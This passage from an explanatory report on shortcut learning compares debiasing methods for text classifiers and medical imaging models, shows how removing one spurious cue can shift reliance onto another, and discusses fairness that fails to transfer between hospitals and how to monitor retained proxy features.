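| HANS, accuracy | RoBERTa | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | BERT | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | RoBERTa | 55.7% | 72.1% |

One method trains a small model on the confirmed cues alone and combines its output with the main model's during training, so the main model gains little from learning what the cues already predict. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 percentage points and lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs by at most 1.2 points. Erasing the cues' directions from BERT's activations was much worse, lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs by about 15 points.

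On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, last-layer retraining did best, though it lowered BERT's overall accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Ravuru and Srivastava compare their results with the 70.1% from earlier work that used hand-labelled demographic groups. The comparison is loose because UNMASK's figure is for the worst of 16 groups, while the earlier work, according to Hill and colleagues, merged all identities into one feature. It still suggests that automatic rules can replace much of the hand-labelling.

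No method was best on both tasks. Retraining only the last layer didn't help with the sentence pairs, and the method that did best there was among the weakest on comments. A higher score can also hide an increase in one type of error. For all eight identities, using UNMASK's rules with the small-model method on comments led to fewer false alarms but more missed abuse than using a list of high-PMI words.

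Debiasing on features that the model did not use did not improve accuracy. On film reviews, where UNMASK had confirmed no rules, accuracy was 92.07% before debiasing and 91.85% or 92.04% after, depending on the method. These figures come from a single training run scored on ordinary reviews, where removing a shortcut would rarely raise accuracy anyway. A better test would have used reviews in which the listed words pointed to the wrong answer.

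### Separating the disease from the confounder

Scans contain few cues that anyone can write as a rule. Feature disentanglement instead tries to separate the evidence for a disease from the evidence for a confounder, such as the patient's sex, inside the network. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared the main methods. Their networks reduced each image to four numbers, two for the disease (*z*₁) and two for the confounder (*z*₂), and most of the methods minimised

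prediction loss + λ × *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

where *D* measures how strongly the two pairs depend on each other and λ sets the size of the penalty. They tested three versions of *D*: distance correlation; mutual information, which an extra network estimates; and maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the two distributions. A fourth method, adversarial training, uses a single set of numbers and changes the network until a second classifier can no longer predict the confounder from them.

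The three data sets were chest X-rays, eye scans, and handwritten digits with thin or thick strokes. For the X-rays, the target was fluid around the lungs and the confounder was sex. For the eye scans, the target was deposits called drusen and the confounder was an artificial image filter. In training, the confounder matched the label 95% of the time. The table gives AUCs on test images where this relationship was reversed, and training times for the X-rays.

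| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 |
| Rebalancing only | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 5 |

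Müller and Berens found that distance correlation with rebalancing was the most consistent method. Mutual information did about as well but was far slower, taking 501 minutes on the digits compared with 3 for distance correlation. Rebalancing alone worked better than its rank suggests. On the X-rays, its AUC was only 0.01 below the best, well within the variation between training runs. The networks trained with rebalancing alone still encoded sex in the numbers meant to represent the disease, though they did not necessarily use it.

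The benefit also depends on how strong the confounding is. On the digits, no method helped much until the confounder matched the label more than 85% of the time. Every method required the confounder to be known in advance, and the benchmark had only one.

### Editing one curve

In an additive model, an expert can change a finished classifier by hand. The model's log-odds are a constant plus one term per feature:

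log-odds = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Each *f* is a curve that a doctor can redraw without affecting the others. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model mostly has this form, so a doctor could set its misleading asthma term to zero, but a second feature may wrongly lower the predicted risk in the same way.

Suppose a pneumonia patient without asthma has a 10% risk of death. Only patients with asthma have an inhaler on record, and all of them do. The model divides the effect of asthma patients' better care equally between the two features.

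| What the hospital does | Asthma term | Inhaler term | Predicted risk with asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the model alone | −0.3 | −0.3 | 5.7% |
| Deletes asthma and retrains | none | −0.6 | 5.7% |
| Sets the asthma term to zero | 0 | −0.3 | 7.6% |
| Sets both terms to zero | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Uses outside evidence about untreated patients | +0.8 | 0 | 20% |

Deleting the asthma feature and retraining doesn't help, because the model shifts the whole effect onto the inhaler feature. Editing the finished model is better, provided the doctor finds both the asthma and inhaler terms. Even then, setting them to zero only makes them neutral. If 20% of asthma patients would die when sent home, the correct asthma term is positive, and the doctor has to get its value from evidence outside the hospital's records.

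### When another cue takes over

The inhaler problem is harder to see in a neural network, which has no curves to inspect. Suppose the newspaper also compresses its photographs more than the estate agent does, and heavy compression matches the label 85% of the time. If the developer crops out every logo and retrains, compression becomes the best single cue, ahead of flames, which match the label 80% of the time.

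Removing one cue can make a network rely more on another. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, trained networks to detect lipstick in photographs of celebrities and found that removing hair colour as a cue made them more sensitive to earrings. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a similar result by Li and others, and Dartmouth Health's knee X-ray networks also switched cues. Müller and Berens describe a COVID-19 collection in which almost all the positive X-rays came from one source. Models could recognise that source from side markers, written annotations or image borders, so removing one of these would leave the others.

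Balancing the sources is therefore safer than removing their marks one at a time. If the newspaper and the estate agent supplied burning and undamaged houses in the same proportions, no mark of the source would predict fire, whether it was the logo, the compression or something nobody had noticed. Zech and colleagues' X-ray networks did best at outside hospitals when pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals.

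Removal can also lower accuracy. The usual reason is that the proxy carried information the other features lack, as the logo did. Khani and Liang show that it can happen even when the other features determine the answer completely. In their example, the target is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ and the proxy is *s* = *z*₁ + *az*₂. The only training case has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Many formulas fit this case, and training tends to choose the one with the smallest weights:

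- without the proxy, the model predicts 2*z*₁;
- with it, the model predicts *z*₁ + *s*, which equals 2*z*₁ + *az*₂.

For a new case with *z*₁ = 0 and *z*₂ = 1, the right answer is 2. The model without the proxy predicts 0 and the model with it predicts *a*. If *a* is 1.5, removing the proxy increases the error from 0.5 to 2. If *a* is −1, removing it reduces the error from 3 to 2. Removing the proxy can therefore help or hurt groups that differ in *z*₂. Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost accuracy with a method that also trains on unlabelled examples.

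### Fairness that doesn't travel

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the benefits of debiasing last when a model moves to a new hospital. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five alternatives that included group DRO and adversarial removal of demographic information. On new images from the same collection, ordinary models missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. The best debiased models closed this gap with similar AUCs.

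The researchers then tested the models on five other collections. Models with higher AUCs in Boston also had higher AUCs elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations of disease and trait had negative correlations, and three more had weak positive ones.

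One model trained in California wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Debiasing the model at the California hospital could not have prevented this gap, because it arose from the move to Boston, which affected the two groups differently.

Removing demographic shortcuts can still help. The models that encoded the least demographic information were on average the fairest at new hospitals, and adversarial removal did better there than the other methods. But it is a mistake to choose a model by its fairness at the hospital that trained it. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* also warns that fairness-aware training often fails on new data, though it cites earlier work for this instead of testing it. Haoran Zhang, a lead researcher on the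 Boston models, told Trafton in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that hospitals should test outside models on their own patients and train their own models when they have enough data.

Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside validation of clinical AI models and relied on the developer's assessment. The agency had approved 882 AI-enabled devices by May 2024, according to Trafton. Yang and colleagues want regulators to consider monitoring how models perform in use, including whether they become less fair.

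### Keeping a proxy under watch

Some features should stay in the model. Yang and colleagues give the example of sex, which directly affects the risk of breast cancer, and recommend that a model's reliance on such a feature match the feature's true causal effect. A proxy that isn't a cause can also be worth keeping if it meets the four conditions for acting on a proxy and the decision would be worse without it. For example, painkiller names are a reasonable candidate to keep in a model that orders a crisis line's queue.

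Anyone who keeps a proxy should write down why it works and what would stop it working. For the phrase "campus referral" in the invented helpline audit, the record would include who gives students the phrase, how far recall among students would fall without it, and which person at the university must warn the helpline before anyone else receives it.

The warning may never come, so the helpline needs its own check. Before the posters went up, half the messages containing the phrase were high-risk. Staff could review these messages in batches of 20 and investigate whenever four or fewer were high-risk. At the old rate, about 0.6% of batches would trigger an investigation by chance. After the posters cut the rate to 5%, more than 99% would. About 23 such messages arrived each week, so the helpline could have found the problem in roughly a week instead of three months.

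That speed depends on counsellors rating conversations promptly. If a model predicts suicide attempts within 90 days, staff have to wait 90 days for its labels. In the meantime, they can track how often each retained feature appears, since a sudden rise or fall may mean that a form, schedule or referral arrangement has changed.

Re-testing on a fixed date catches slower changes that checks on small batches can miss. Auditors can repeat the counterfactual edits and compare the classifier with a version trained without the proxy. They should use recent cases from every site that relies on the classifier, because the proxy will always look useful on the original data.
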